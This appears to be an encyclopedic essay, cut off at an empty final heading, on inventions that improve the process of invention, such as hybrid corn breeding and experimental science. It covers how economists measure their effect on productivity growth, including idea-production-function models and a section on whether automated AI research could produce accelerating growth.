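# Inventions of better methods of invention and their measured effect on growth

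## What is a better method of invention?

A method of invention is a technique, or a way of organising research, that makes later discoveries easier. Examples include the microscope and the company laboratory with a permanent research staff. Unlike an ordinary invention, a method of invention affects the economy mostly through the later inventions it helps researchers make. Historians and economists study these methods largely to explain why technology kept improving after the Industrial Revolution, when earlier bursts of invention had died away.

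The phrase "the invention of the method of invention" comes from the English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1925), who used it for what he considered the nineteenth century's greatest invention in *Science and the modern world*, in the chapter *The Nineteenth Century*. He gave no figures for his account, but told readers to look past the railways, telegraphs and synthetic dyes to the method that had produced them. He thought writing was a greater invention than the steam engine, but said it took something like a thousand years to develop, against about a hundred for the engine, and that nobody was expecting a next step when it finally became common. By the nineteenth century, he argued, people did expect one. Engineers and scientists had learned to turn scientific ideas into working products by a "disciplined attack upon one difficulty after another", and German technical schools and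 universities had learned to train people for that work, so progress no longer waited for the occasional genius.

In *Hybrid Corn*, a University of Chicago dissertation on the spread of hybrid maize across American farms, the economist Griliches (1957) called the hybrid "an invention of a method of inventing". To make a hybrid, a breeder fertilises corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and discards the poor lines. The surviving inbred lines are weak and worth little in themselves, but crossing two unrelated ones restores the vigour, and some of the crosses clearly outperform the original corn. The botanist G. H. Shull proposed this method in 1908, but it was no use to farmers at first because the crossed seed had to grow on one of the weak parents, which gave a small, expensive crop of seed in sizes that did not suit planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut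 Agricultural Experiment Station, solved this problem by suggesting that breeders cross two of the crosses with each other (the "double cross").

A hybrid that an Iowa farmer might have bought in 1938 was an ordinary invention. It suited a certain length of growing season, so, as Griliches (1960) explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, it was much more likely to do well east or west of its home than north or south. A farmer in Alabama could do little with it. The double cross, by contrast, was a procedure for breeding hybrids, and a breeder in Alabama could apply it to lines that tolerated local insects and diseases to produce a variety for Alabama.

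A method of invention produces nothing until people do research with it, and its benefits arrive at the pace of that research. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, stress that hybridisation gave farmers no usable seed until each growing zone had its own breeding programme. Hybrids went from 6 to 90 percent of Iowa's corn acreage between 1935 and 1940, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10 percent until after 1948. Farmers in West Africa waited about seventy years longer than Iowans.

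Evenson and Kislev also have a model of research that makes the distinction exact. Each trial is a draw from a pool of possible varieties, some worth more than others, and the breeder keeps the best. After *n* draws the expected value of the best one is roughly

*E*(*n*) = *a* + *b* ln *n*

where *a* reflects how good the pool is and *b* how much the varieties in it differ. The next draw adds about *b*/*n*, so the search gets less rewarding as it goes on: moving from 10 trials to 20 adds 0.69*b*, and so does moving from 1,000 to 2,000. An ordinary invention, in these terms, is the best draw so far. A better method changes the search. It may make trials cheaper, in which case halving the cost doubles *n* on the same budget and adds 0.69*b*, once. Or it may improve the pool, as breeders do when they bring in parent plants from related species or from collections abroad, and then every later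 draw is better too. Evenson and Kislev call this second kind of change "recharge".

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, use a narrower definition. They apply Griliches's phrase to machine learning and reserve it for tools that open up a new way of working. Many other research tools only make an existing kind of research cheaper or better. A lens in a pair of spectacles is a product, but lenses in microscopes and telescopes made visible what nobody had seen before, and whole fields of inquiry followed. How widely a method applies is a separate matter. The Oncomouse, a mouse engineered for research, changed biomedical science but is irrelevant to aerospace.

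Cockburn and colleagues also distinguish methods of invention from general purpose technologies, which spread across many sectors, keep improving, and lead to further inventions in the sectors that use them. The electric motor is the standard example. They think digital computing was both, and that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) may be too. In practice, it is hard to tell a new way of working from a cheaper version of an old one, since a tool that cuts the cost of a trial a thousandfold makes it possible to run searches that nobody would have begun before. The broad definition, anything that makes later discoveries easier, avoids having to decide each case.

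In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) sort methods of invention into improvements in observation, analysis, communication and organisation, so a university or a printing press can qualify as well as an instrument. They also hold that such methods yield a sustained rise in productivity growth by lowering the cost of research, whereas the boost from an ordinary innovation fades once everyone has adopted it. They cite Whitehead for this, but he made no measurements. If the term includes lasting growth, every method of invention produces it by definition, so it is better to leave growth out of the definition and measure it separately.

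Several changes since 1600 are candidates:

- **Experimental science** took organised form in the seventeenth century. The Royal Society of London dates from 1660.
- **Professional engineering** emerged in Britain after about 1760. Before then, as Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, found, engineers were almost absent from the patent record.
- **The industrial research laboratory**, a permanent company unit, separate from production, whose staff do research, grew up in the German dye industry in the late nineteenth century. General Electric opened its laboratory in 1900.
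- **Statistical methods** for designing and reading experiments spread after 1925, when Ronald Fisher, who worked at an English agricultural station, published a handbook for research workers.
- **Organised agricultural research** is older than Fisher's book. In the United States the Hatch Act of 1887 paid for state experiment stations, and a national corn-breeding programme joined several of them together in 1925.
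- **Peer review**, in which other specialists judge a paper before a journal prints it, goes back to the 1830s at the Royal Society, although many journals did without it until well into the twentieth century.
- **Artificial intelligence** is the newest. Cockburn and colleagues date the turn of machine-learning research towards applications to about 2009, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Measuring the effect

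The usual measure of an economy's technology is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Nobody observes it directly. Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year, labour 1 percent and capital 3 percent, and capital earns a third of national income. The inputs account for two thirds of 1 percent plus one third of 3 percent, or about 1.7 percent, and the remaining 1.3 percent is TFP growth. Economists call this remainder the "residual". *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth* (Diamond, 2004) recounts how Griliches spent most of his career trying to explain it.

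Because TFP is a remainder, it includes every error in the other terms and the effects of everything else that happened in the economy that year, so the contribution of one research method is very hard to pick out. TFP also responds slowly. Baily and colleagues note that engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity from information technology came about fifty years later. An economist relying on TFP in 1975 might well have concluded that the transistor did not matter much.

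Patents are closer to the act of inventing. But a plain count is a poor measure, because many patents are worthless and the number granted depends on the law at the time. Researchers therefore weight each patent by how often later patents cite it. This measure is also flawed, because citation habits have changed over the decades, older patents have had longer to collect citations, and the US Patent Office did not record citations before the mid-1940s.

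Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy scored more than nine million American patents filed since 1836 by comparing their wording, as Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?* (2019) describes. A patent scores high if its text is unlike earlier patents and like later ones, so the first patent to mention electricity scores much higher than the thousandth. The score picked out the landmark inventions of the past two centuries better than citation counts did, and when a sector had 30 percent more innovation than average, its productivity tended to be up to 11 percent higher. This is a correlation, and productive sectors may simply attract inventors. The score also depends on later patents, so it is of almost no use yet for judging patents from the past few years, which are the ones that matter for AI. Some of the most important methods, such as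 the controlled experiment, were never patented.

Crop yields have the advantage of being physical quantities. Hybrids gave about 15 to 20 percent more corn per acre than the older varieties, and Griliches found that the percentage varied little from place to place. Yields on actual farms are harder to interpret, since farmers were changing their fertiliser and much else in the same decades. Yield figures also leave out what the extra corn cost to grow.

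Rates of return take costs into account. The internal rate of return is the yearly interest rate at which a project's discounted benefits equal its discounted costs. The benefit–cost ratio is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs, at an interest rate the analyst chooses. Suppose a research programme costs 100 once and saves farmers 10 a year for ever. Its internal rate of return is 10 percent, but its benefit–cost ratio is 2 at a discount rate of 5 percent and 5 at a discount rate of 2 percent. Griliches (1958) estimated such returns for hybrid corn in *Research Costs and Social Returns*. These figures can show that research was well worth paying for, but the programme in the example raises farmers' income once and does not change its growth rate afterwards. The evaluated programmes are also a biased sample, because people are more inclined to evaluate research that succeeded.

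Science that never reaches a patent or a field can be measured by citations between papers. Diamond reports a consensus that heavily cited articles are generally better, and a remark by Griliches and a co-author that citations are an uncertain metric but the best available. Griliches's own record shows that early citation counts can miss a paper's eventual influence. The journal version of his hybrid corn study, published in October 1957, drew about 35 citations in its first ten years, which ranked it 24th among his publications. By 2002 it had about 549 and ranked first.

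### The missing comparison

None of these measures shows what would have happened without the method. A single product can be easy to test by planting the hybrid next to the old variety and weighing the harvest. The method has to be compared with what American breeders would have achieved by spending the same money and time on some other way of improving corn. They would also have made progress, since most of the Green Revolution varieties, which spread through Latin America and Asia from the mid-1960s, came from crossing and selection without the hybrid step. The gap between hybrid and unimproved corn therefore overstates what the double cross contributed, by an amount that field trials can't measure.

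A better method's effect becomes harder to measure as the method spreads, because less is left to compare it with. By 1959 close to 100 percent of the acreage in most of the Corn Belt carried hybrid seed, so almost no ordinary farmland there was left to serve as a control. The land still planted with older varieties was in places such as western Kansas and Nebraska, where yields were so low and erratic that hybrids were not profitable. Those yields also make it a poor comparison.

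Differences in timing help somewhat in measuring the effect of hybrid corn, since Iowa had hybrids about a dozen years before parts of Alabama. But seed companies went first to the places where they expected the largest profits. Griliches found a rank correlation of 0.7 between how densely an area grew corn and how early the companies entered it. Early and late areas differed in the quality of their corn land before hybrids arrived.

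The other approach is to compare countries. Hanlon does this for engineers, using British and French patents from 1791 to 1843. France had no matching rise in engineer-inventors, which supports the view that the profession was a British development. The control is imperfect, because many of the engineers working in France were British and because France went through a revolution and two decades of war in those years. Statistics and peer review are even harder to study this way, because almost every country and scientific discipline now uses them.

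The same difficulty affects the overall growth record. Baily and colleagues point out that earlier digital technology may already be part of the productivity trend and may now be contributing less to it. Generative AI would then have to match the effect of earlier machine learning just to keep growth where it is. Steady growth is therefore consistent with a new method contributing a great deal or nothing at all.

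### The dispute over AI

These measurements also bear on an argument about AI. Recursive self-improvement is when a system improves its own ability to make improvements. Some AI researchers expect that once AI does the research that improves AI, its capability will accelerate rapidly, which they call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics such as the AI researcher François Chollet answer that science has been improving its own instruments and institutions for centuries without such an explosion. Whitehead had made a similar observation. After praising the new method, he described the last twenty years of the nineteenth century as one of the dullest stages of thought since the First Crusade, a time when every science progressed rapidly but mostly within ideas it already accepted.

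Those who expect an explosion reply that AI differs from every earlier method. The microscope made biologists more productive but did not increase their number. An AI system that can do research is itself a researcher, its owners can run as many copies as their computers allow, and the copies' discoveries may help build a better system. If that is right, the history of hybrid corn and corporate laboratories is a poor guide. The sceptics' argument also holds only if the earlier methods made research substantially more productive. If they did little, the absence of an explosion after them is no evidence about what a large improvement would do.

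## How would a one-off gain differ from a compounding one?

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced the version from which studies of research productivity usually start:

*dA/dt* = θ *S*^λ *A*^φ

*A* is the stock of technology, which economists usually measure by TFP, and *dA/dt* is the amount researchers add to it in a year. *S* is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplication. Doubling the number of researchers doubles discoveries if λ is 1, but raises them by only about 68 percent if λ is ¾, because some researchers work on the same problems.

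The exponent φ represents the net effect of past discoveries on new ones. In a later survey, *Growth and Ideas*, Jones describes two opposing forces. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, but they may also have used up some of the easier ones. φ is positive if past discoveries help on balance and negative if they hinder.

The remaining parameter, θ, determines how much a given number of researchers discover with a given stock of knowledge. Most papers treat it as a constant. A better method of invention raises θ. If λ is 1, a plant breeder who learns to run trials at half the cost doubles θ for plant breeding.

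Dividing both sides by *A* turns the equation into one for the growth rate of technology:

growth = θ *S*^λ / *A*^(1−φ)

### One improvement in method

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, set both λ and φ to 1. The bottom of the fraction is then 1 at any level of technology, so growth is θ*S*. If θ doubles, growth doubles permanently, which economists call a growth effect. To justify φ = 1, Romer argued that an engineer today is more productive than one with the same years of college a century ago because she can draw on all the design problems solved in between. He assumed that her productivity rises in proportion to the stock of solved problems. He admitted that this made endless growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that only evidence could show whether research opportunities were running out. In 1990 he saw no sign that they were.

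Jones objected that research effort had risen without a matching rise in growth. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. In Romer's equation, an eightfold rise in research effort, *S*, raises the growth rate eightfold. But American income per person has grown at about 1.8 percent a year since 1870, and it grew slightly more slowly after 1970 than in the 1950s and 1960s.

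Jones therefore took φ to be below 1. The bottom of the fraction now rises as technology improves, so research effort has to keep growing just to keep growth constant. If *S* grows at a rate *n*, the growth of technology settles at

λ*n* / (1−φ)

and θ does not appear in it. A better method does raise growth at first. But technology then improves faster, the bottom of the fraction catches up with the top, and growth slides back to its old rate. In Jones (2002), *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, the terms for such a change are a temporarily high growth rate and a long-run level effect: technology stays permanently higher than it would have been, but it no longer pulls further ahead.

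Suppose that λ = 1, 1−φ = 3.1 and research effort grows 4.3 percent a year, roughly what the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated for the United States since 1930. Steady growth is then 4.3 / 3.1, or about 1.4 percent a year. If a new method doubles θ overnight, growth jumps to 2.8 percent. Tracing growth after that requires the exact solution of the equation, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) derive in *Estimating Idea Production*. In that solution, *A*^(1−φ) rises over any period in proportion to θ times the accumulated research effort. The numbers above give this path.

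| Years after θ doubles | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | the same |
| 9 | 2.1% | 9% higher |
| 25 | 1.7% | 18% higher |
| 50 | 1.5% | 23% higher |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% higher |

The extra growth has halved after nine years. Technology ends up 2^(1/3.1) times as high as on its old path, or 25 percent higher, which is also what sixteen years of ordinary growth would have added. The two match because, with λ = 1, doubling θ has the same effect as doubling research effort, which takes sixteen years at 4.3 percent growth. The new method therefore ends up putting technology sixteen years ahead of schedule and keeping it there. Under Romer's assumptions, the same doubling of θ, from the same starting growth rate, would have made technology four times as high as its old path after a century.

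The growth record alone can't determine the size of the level effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = ¾ and 1−φ = 2.4. Their ratio is 0.31, almost the same as 1/3.1, so both sets of values imply nearly the same steady growth for the same research effort. But with the paper's values, doubling θ raises technology by a third, and the boost takes longer to fade.

The difference between a growth effect and a level effect is also a matter of degree. Jones grants that the evidence on research effort does not necessarily rule out φ = 0.95, and that the economics of 0.95 can't be very different from that of 1. If φ were 0.95 and research effort grew just fast enough to sustain growth of 1.4 percent, growth would still be about 2.6 percent a century after θ doubled. For practical purposes that is a growth effect. In the worked example, though, φ is −2.1, far below 1.

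In the late 1990s, several economists tried to explain the steady growth record while keeping the permanent growth effect. Jones's survey discusses models by Young, Peretto, Howitt and others in which the number of different products rises with population and growth depends on research effort per product. A larger population has more researchers, but they are spread over more products, so the growth rate stays level. A better θ would still raise it permanently. Jones replies that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population. If it grows more slowly, growth speeds up as population rises, which the record contradicts. If it grows faster, the boost fades as before. His own model also needs something that grows in proportion to itself, but he thinks population is the least objectionable place for that assumption, since twice as many people can be expected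 to have about twice as many children.

### Methods that keep improving

If a new method is a one-off gain, it may still be one of a series. Let θ itself grow at a rate μ. Steady growth becomes

(λ*n* + μ) / (1−φ)

which is faster than before, but still constant. In the worked example, methods that improved 1 percent a year would lift growth from 1.4 to 1.7 percent. Holding growth at 2.8 percent would take a μ of 4.3 percent, in other words a doubling of θ every sixteen years without end. If the improvements ever stopped, growth would drift back to 1.4 percent.

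Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, sees the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the invention of a new method of invention that sped up technological progress in the long run. With φ below 1, a single rise in θ can't raise growth permanently. For growth to stay higher, the new method must have been the first of many, or it must have come with a lasting rise in the growth of research effort, for instance because inventing became an occupation that drew in more people every decade.

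A series of level effects is easily mistaken for a growth effect. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) estimates that only about 20 percent of American growth since the Second World War came from population growth in the countries that produce ideas, the one source he expects to last. The other 80 percent came from rising education and a rising share of workers in research. These were level effects, but they followed each other so smoothly that growth looked steady. The share of workers in research can't rise past 100 percent, so its contribution must eventually end. Jones therefore argues that the United States has grown well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years.

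Better methods may also help to produce better methods, which makes the gain a compounding one. Good microscopes, for example, help instrument makers check their lenses. If θ in the equation rises by ψ percent for every 1 percent rise in technology, *A*, the effect is the same as adding ψ to φ. So the compounding that sceptics of an intelligence explosion point to, in which science keeps improving its own instruments, is already part of φ as economists measure it. If φ is about −2, the growing difficulty of the remaining problems more than cancelled the help that each generation's tools surely gave in building the next, and this compounding would have had to be far stronger to make growth accelerate.

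### When technology supplies the researchers

In all of these cases research effort comes from outside the equation. It grows because there are more people, or because more of them work in research. Now suppose that *S* rises in proportion to *A*, as it would if better AI software allowed the same computers to run proportionally more AI researchers. With units chosen so that *S* = *A*, the growth rate becomes

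growth = θ *A*^(λ − (1−φ))

If λ is smaller than 1−φ, the exponent is negative and growth slows as technology improves. If λ is larger, every advance makes the next one come faster. The condition for acceleration is therefore

λ / (1−φ) > 1

Erdil and colleagues call this ratio *r*, the "returns to research effort". In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how progress at a fully automated AI laboratory would fade if *r* were below 1, continue at the same rate if *r* were exactly 1, and accelerate for as long as *r* stayed above 1.

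The difference is large. Suppose λ = 1 and technology takes ten years to double the first time. With 1−φ = 3.1, each doubling takes 4.3 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 43 years and the third 184. With 1−φ = 1, every doubling takes ten years. With 1−φ = 0.7, the second takes about eight years and the third between six and seven, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into 53 years. Some other limit, such as the time experiments take, would stop the process before then. The evidence for AI software is uncertain. The study that Chan and colleagues rely on gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

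Here, doubling θ still doubles growth at once, but whether growth then rises or falls depends only on *r*. If *r* is below 1, growth still fades, but from a higher starting point. If *r* is above 1, growth would have risen anyway, and the better method makes it rise sooner.

The simple condition assumes that AI can do all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption and holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed. More efficient software works like "population growth for automated researchers", since each computer then does the work of more of them. But if a research project needs every one of its tasks done and AI can do only nine tenths of them, extra AI researchers soon add little, because the remaining tenth still depends on people. Tadepalli derives two conditions. First, the effective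 number of AI researchers must grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of discovery, which is the simple condition adjusted for how many researchers each advance adds. Second, the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other, because automating more tasks without adding researchers only spreads the same computing power more thinly. Tadepalli leaves out the computing that experiments need, which could be a further bottleneck.

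For a whole economy the condition can be looser. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers what happens if people reinvest the extra output in more machines and more AI workers, including research workers. Research effort then grows faster than it would from better technology alone. The condition becomes *r* + *d* > 1, where *d* is the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that investment can multiply rise by 1 percent. An *r* of 0.32, the figure implied by Bloom and colleagues, would still allow explosive growth if *d* were above 0.68. So a low *r* for the economy rules out acceleration when the supply of researchers grows only in proportion to technology, but not in general.

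A link similar to the one from *A* to *S* has operated before, through population. Jones's survey sets out a model by the economist Ronald Lee in which people live near subsistence, so any improvement in technology lets more of them survive. A small population might need a thousand years to find a new idea. That idea feeds more people, and the larger population might find the next one in 800 years. Repeated over millennia, this produces slow and then rapidly accelerating growth, which roughly fits the history of world population before the twentieth century. The process ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so that better technology no longer led to more people who could do research.

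### What the historical cases can measure

Field trials, laboratory records and patent counts can show how far a new method raised θ in its own field. A dated sequence of such gains gives some idea of μ. Records of growth and research effort, taken together, are evidence about φ because they show how much more effort steady progress required.

These estimates are rough. Erdil and colleagues point out that fitting one equation with three unknown constants requires technology levels for at least four dates, even if the data contain no noise. Often no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference. Bloom and colleagues considered using the falling price of light as a test, but gave up because the research behind it ranged from electric generators to LEDs. The level of technology can be just as hard to measure. Depending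 on which national income series is used, Chinese TFP grew either 3.6 percent a year between 1978 and 2004 or hardly at all.

Separating μ from φ is harder still. The figure of 3.1 assumes that θ is constant, so 1−φ is the growth rate of research effort divided by that of technology. If methods were improving by 1 percent a year, the same record implies that 1−φ is about 3.8. In that case, the difficulty of making discoveries was rising faster than the usual estimate implies, and better methods offset part of the rise. Growth figures for the whole economy are consistent with both cases. Studies of single methods can at least narrow the range, because they measure changes in θ directly.

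We can't learn much about the link from *A* to *S* by studying past methods, because the number of human researchers depended on births, schooling and budgets. Richer countries spent more on research, but better technology also raised researchers' wages, so a country that spent a constant share of its income on research could hire only about the same share of its people. Estimating the strength of this link for AI systems that do research requires data on AI itself.

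## Did experimental science speed up growth?

Experimental science is the oldest modern method of invention and probably the broadest, since experiments can answer questions about pumps as well as blood. Its most famous early advocate was the English lawyer and statesman Francis Bacon. In *The Great Instauration* (1620), he complained that learning had stood still while the mechanical arts improved. He wanted scholars to work together to collect facts and run experiments, and he expected useful inventions to follow. In 1660, a group of his admirers founded the Royal Society of London to work this way.

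Research on pumps illustrates what the new approach changed. Followers of Aristotle believed that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could lift water to any height. Koschnick (2026) recounts in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* that people were surprised when such pumps failed above about 10 metres. A rival explanation was that the weight of the air pushes water up the pipe and can support only so much of it. Robert Boyle, one of the Royal Society's founders, tested this by putting a mercury barometer inside a glass vessel and pumping out the air, and the mercury fell.

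This was a controlled trial because Boyle changed only the air around the barometer. He published his measurements with a long description of the apparatus so that other people could repeat the work or find fault with it. The Jesuit Francis Line objected that an invisible thread held the mercury up. Boyle answered him in 1662 with new measurements, which showed that squeezing air into half the space doubles its pressure, the rule now called Boyle's law. The Society made these practices routine. Members watched experiments at its meetings, and in 1665 its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, began to publish a journal.

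People had done experiments long before the Royal Society was founded in 1660. The Society made it more likely that somebody would catch errors and that strangers could build on correct results. If research is a search among many possibilities, publication keeps people from repeating each other's trials, so the same money pays for more new ones.

### Mokyr's feedback theory

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, treats this change as central to explaining modern growth. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he starts from the fact that earlier waves of invention, such as mechanical clocks in the late Middle Ages and cast iron in the fifteenth century, soon died away. The wave that began in Britain around 1760 "did not peter out", in his words as quoted by Hanlon.

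Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about how nature works and includes both scientific laws and plain facts, such as the properties of a metal. Prescriptive knowledge is about how to do things, such as building a pump or breeding cattle. People can improve a technique without knowing why it works, but they have to rely on luck and trial and error. Knowing more about nature helps them choose which changes to try. Practice also helps science, because a machine that fails may expose a false theory, and a technique that works for no known reason gives scientists something to explain.

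Koschnick illustrates this with waterwheels, drawing on the historian Terry Reynolds. Mathematicians such as Leonhard Euler tried to predict how a wheel should behave. Their early predictions were usually wrong, but they gave engineers specific questions to test. John Smeaton and others built working models, varied the design systematically and measured the output. Traditional wheels had converted about 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy into useful work, and the improved ones converted 60 to 80 percent. The measurements also helped correct the theory of moving fluids.

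Mokyr argues that for most of history this feedback was absent, or even negative when false theories misled the people who used them. Before Galileo, for example, builders scaled up bridges and ships in simple proportion, which often led to structural failure. In his account, the feedback became positive in the eighteenth century, as public lectures, encyclopaedias and learned societies brought scholars and craftsmen into regular contact.

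Mokyr uses "positive feedback" to mean that growth in one kind of knowledge "increases the marginal product of the other". This is weaker than the condition for self-sustaining growth. In the idea production function, his claim amounts to a rise in φ, the net help that past discoveries give to new ones. As long as φ stays below 1, growth still depends on rising research effort. So even if Mokyr is right about the direction of the feedback, explaining why growth lasted may require something else.

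### Testing the theory on book titles

Koschnick's paper is the first attempt to test the theory with numbers. It uses a catalogue of 285,985 titles printed in England or in English between 1600 and 1800, and short descriptions of patents from 1700 onwards. The titles are informative because English publishers of the period used the whole title page to summarise the book, in about 55 words on average.

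Few books of that age cite others in a form that anyone can count, so Koschnick compared their wording, on the same principle as the scoring of American patents by Kelly and his co-authors. He took a language model trained largely on early modern English and trained it further on the titles and patents, so that it would treat a "fire engine" as a steam engine and phlogiston (a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off) as ordinary chemistry. The model converts each title into a list of 768 numbers, and titles with similar meanings get similar lists. From these he calculated two ratios:

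innovation = similarity to the field's next 20 years / similarity to the field's past

received spillover = similarity to the other kind of knowledge / its peers' similarity to the other kind

A title that scores 0.66 against the future and 0.60 against the past has an index of 1.1 on the first ratio, which means its field moved towards it. The second ratio compares a title with the most similar recent titles in its own field, and measures whether it came closer than they did to what the other side had published in the previous 20 years. Each similarity is an average over the 20 closest titles.

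For propositional knowledge, Koschnick used books on applied physics, astronomy, mathematics and chemistry, plus encyclopaedias. For prescriptive knowledge, he used technical books, works on navigation and scientific instruments, and patents. He left out medicine and the life sciences. Only about 11,000 of the roughly 300,000 texts fall into these groups. He asked whether, among titles in the same subject and year, those that drew more on the other kind of knowledge were more innovative. The main results rest on about 3,000 titles in each direction, dated between 1640 and 1779.

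Before 1720, practical works that drew more on science were less innovative than other practical works. Some of them described devices that made no economic sense, such as a burning glass for melting metal. The relationship changed sign in the 1720s and 1730s and was clearly positive from 1740. In 1760–79, a doubling of the spillover from science was associated with a 10.6 percent higher innovation index. Scientific works that drew more on practical knowledge were no more innovative until 1740, but by 1760–79 a doubling of that spillover was associated with an 8.3 percent higher index. For patents alone, the link with science appeared only in 1760–79, when a doubling was associated with a 9.4 percent higher index in a sample of 784.

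The results could reflect changes in English prose, if fashionable titles looked both more scientific and more like later titles. Koschnick therefore repeated the calculation with spillovers from fields that should not matter, such as poetry, drama and prophecies. None of these showed a rising link or one as large as the real one. He then tested all 44 subjects outside his two groups. In 1760–79 none of them had as strong a link in either direction, which would happen about 2 percent of the time if the real fields were no different from the rest. In 1740–59 only medicine, as an influence on science, had a stronger link, and medicine is arguably a science that he had excluded. He also had a modern language model rewrite every title in plain English, which replaced more than half the words. The positive links after 1740 remained.

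The innovation index is a noisy measure. Its correlation with later references to eighteenth-century patents is only 0.02, against 0.25 with citations of modern American patents. It also measures attention, not correctness, so a book attacking a famous theory scores well because the theory was famous. Random noise normally makes a real link look weaker, so noise alone probably didn't produce the pattern. But the estimates are associations between titles, and a talented author may have read widely and written influential books without the reading having caused the influence.

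Koschnick also tested the role of the experimental programme itself by measuring how close the wording of titles from 1740 to 1779 came to lists of terms for precise measurement, Newtonian mechanics and the scientific method. Practical works gained more from science when their wording was close to the measurement terms. A 1% increase in spillover went with about 0.10% more innovation for an average title and about 0.13% more for one a standard deviation closer to those terms. Closeness to Newtonian terms made no significant difference for practical works, but for scientific works drawing on practice, being a standard deviation closer nearly doubled the link, from 0.07% to 0.13%. Closeness to the terms for scientific method had a similar effect. With all three lists in the same calculation, only the Newtonian one still had a detectable effect on scientific works, and only at the loosest conventional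 level of significance. The lists overlap too much for the data to separate their effects well.

Practical works by fellows of the Royal Society also drew about 9 percent more on science than other practical works did, and those by members of the Society of Arts, founded in 1754 to encourage useful knowledge, drew about 13 percent more. The societies may have exposed their members to new ideas, or they may have attracted people who already read outside their trade.

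These figures show only whether knowledge that passed between science and practice was productive. They are not growth rates and, as Koschnick points out, don't measure how much knowledge people were producing. For a rough calculation, suppose that a 1 percent advance in science increases its spillover to practice by 1 percent, and vice versa. With the 1760–79 estimates of 0.146 and 0.114, a 1 percent advance in science improves practice by 0.146 percent, which improves science by a further 0.017 percent. A self-sustaining loop would have to return the full 1 percent. The calculation can't refute Mokyr, because an index of textual similarity is not a quantity of knowledge, but the estimates don't show that the feedback was strong enough to sustain growth by itself.

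### When productivity began to grow

The most useful evidence on the timing of growth comes from wages. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using building workers' wages and the size of the population. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, more people means less land for each worker and therefore lower wages. The Black Death of 1348 killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, so it can be used to measure this effect. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, the economists found that a 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent. At that rate, halving the population raises wages by about 62 percent with no change in technology. Any rise in wages beyond what population can explain counts as productivity growth.

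By 1630 population and wages had returned to almost exactly their 1300 levels, so productivity can hardly have changed between those dates. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which they could do only if productivity was growing. Estimates of how fast it grew depend on what else the calculation includes.

| What the calculation allows for | 1250–1600 | 1600–1810 | After 1810 |
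|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% per decade | 4% | 19% |
| Also buildings, machines and other capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Also the falling importance of land after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the estimates in the last row. Steam engines burned coal, so producing energy no longer required land for fodder, and they count the resulting growth separately from productivity. By these estimates, productivity grew about 0.2 percent a year for two centuries and then about 0.5 percent a year. Other estimates differ a good deal. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose 96 percent from 1500 to 1850.

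Growth most likely began about 1600, sixty years before the Royal Society and twenty before Bacon's book, but the date is uncertain. The simplest version of the calculation gives a 60 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680. The chance that the Royal Society was founded before growth began is therefore between 27 and 40 percent. Growth also did not jump after 1660. In the same simple version, it averaged 3.2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810. The last average covers 130 years and could hide a rise after 1740, when Koschnick's links turned positive.

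Experimental science probably did not start English productivity growth, though it may have helped speed it up after 1800. The size of that acceleration limits how much science can have contributed. On the preferred figures, fifty years of growth at 5 percent a decade instead of 2 percent left productivity about 16 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The same calculation with the figures in the middle row gives about 80 percent. The larger number may be fairer for judging methods of invention, because the steam engine, which made land less important, was itself an invention. Either way, other changes in those years would also account for part of the gain.

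### Towns with more readers of science

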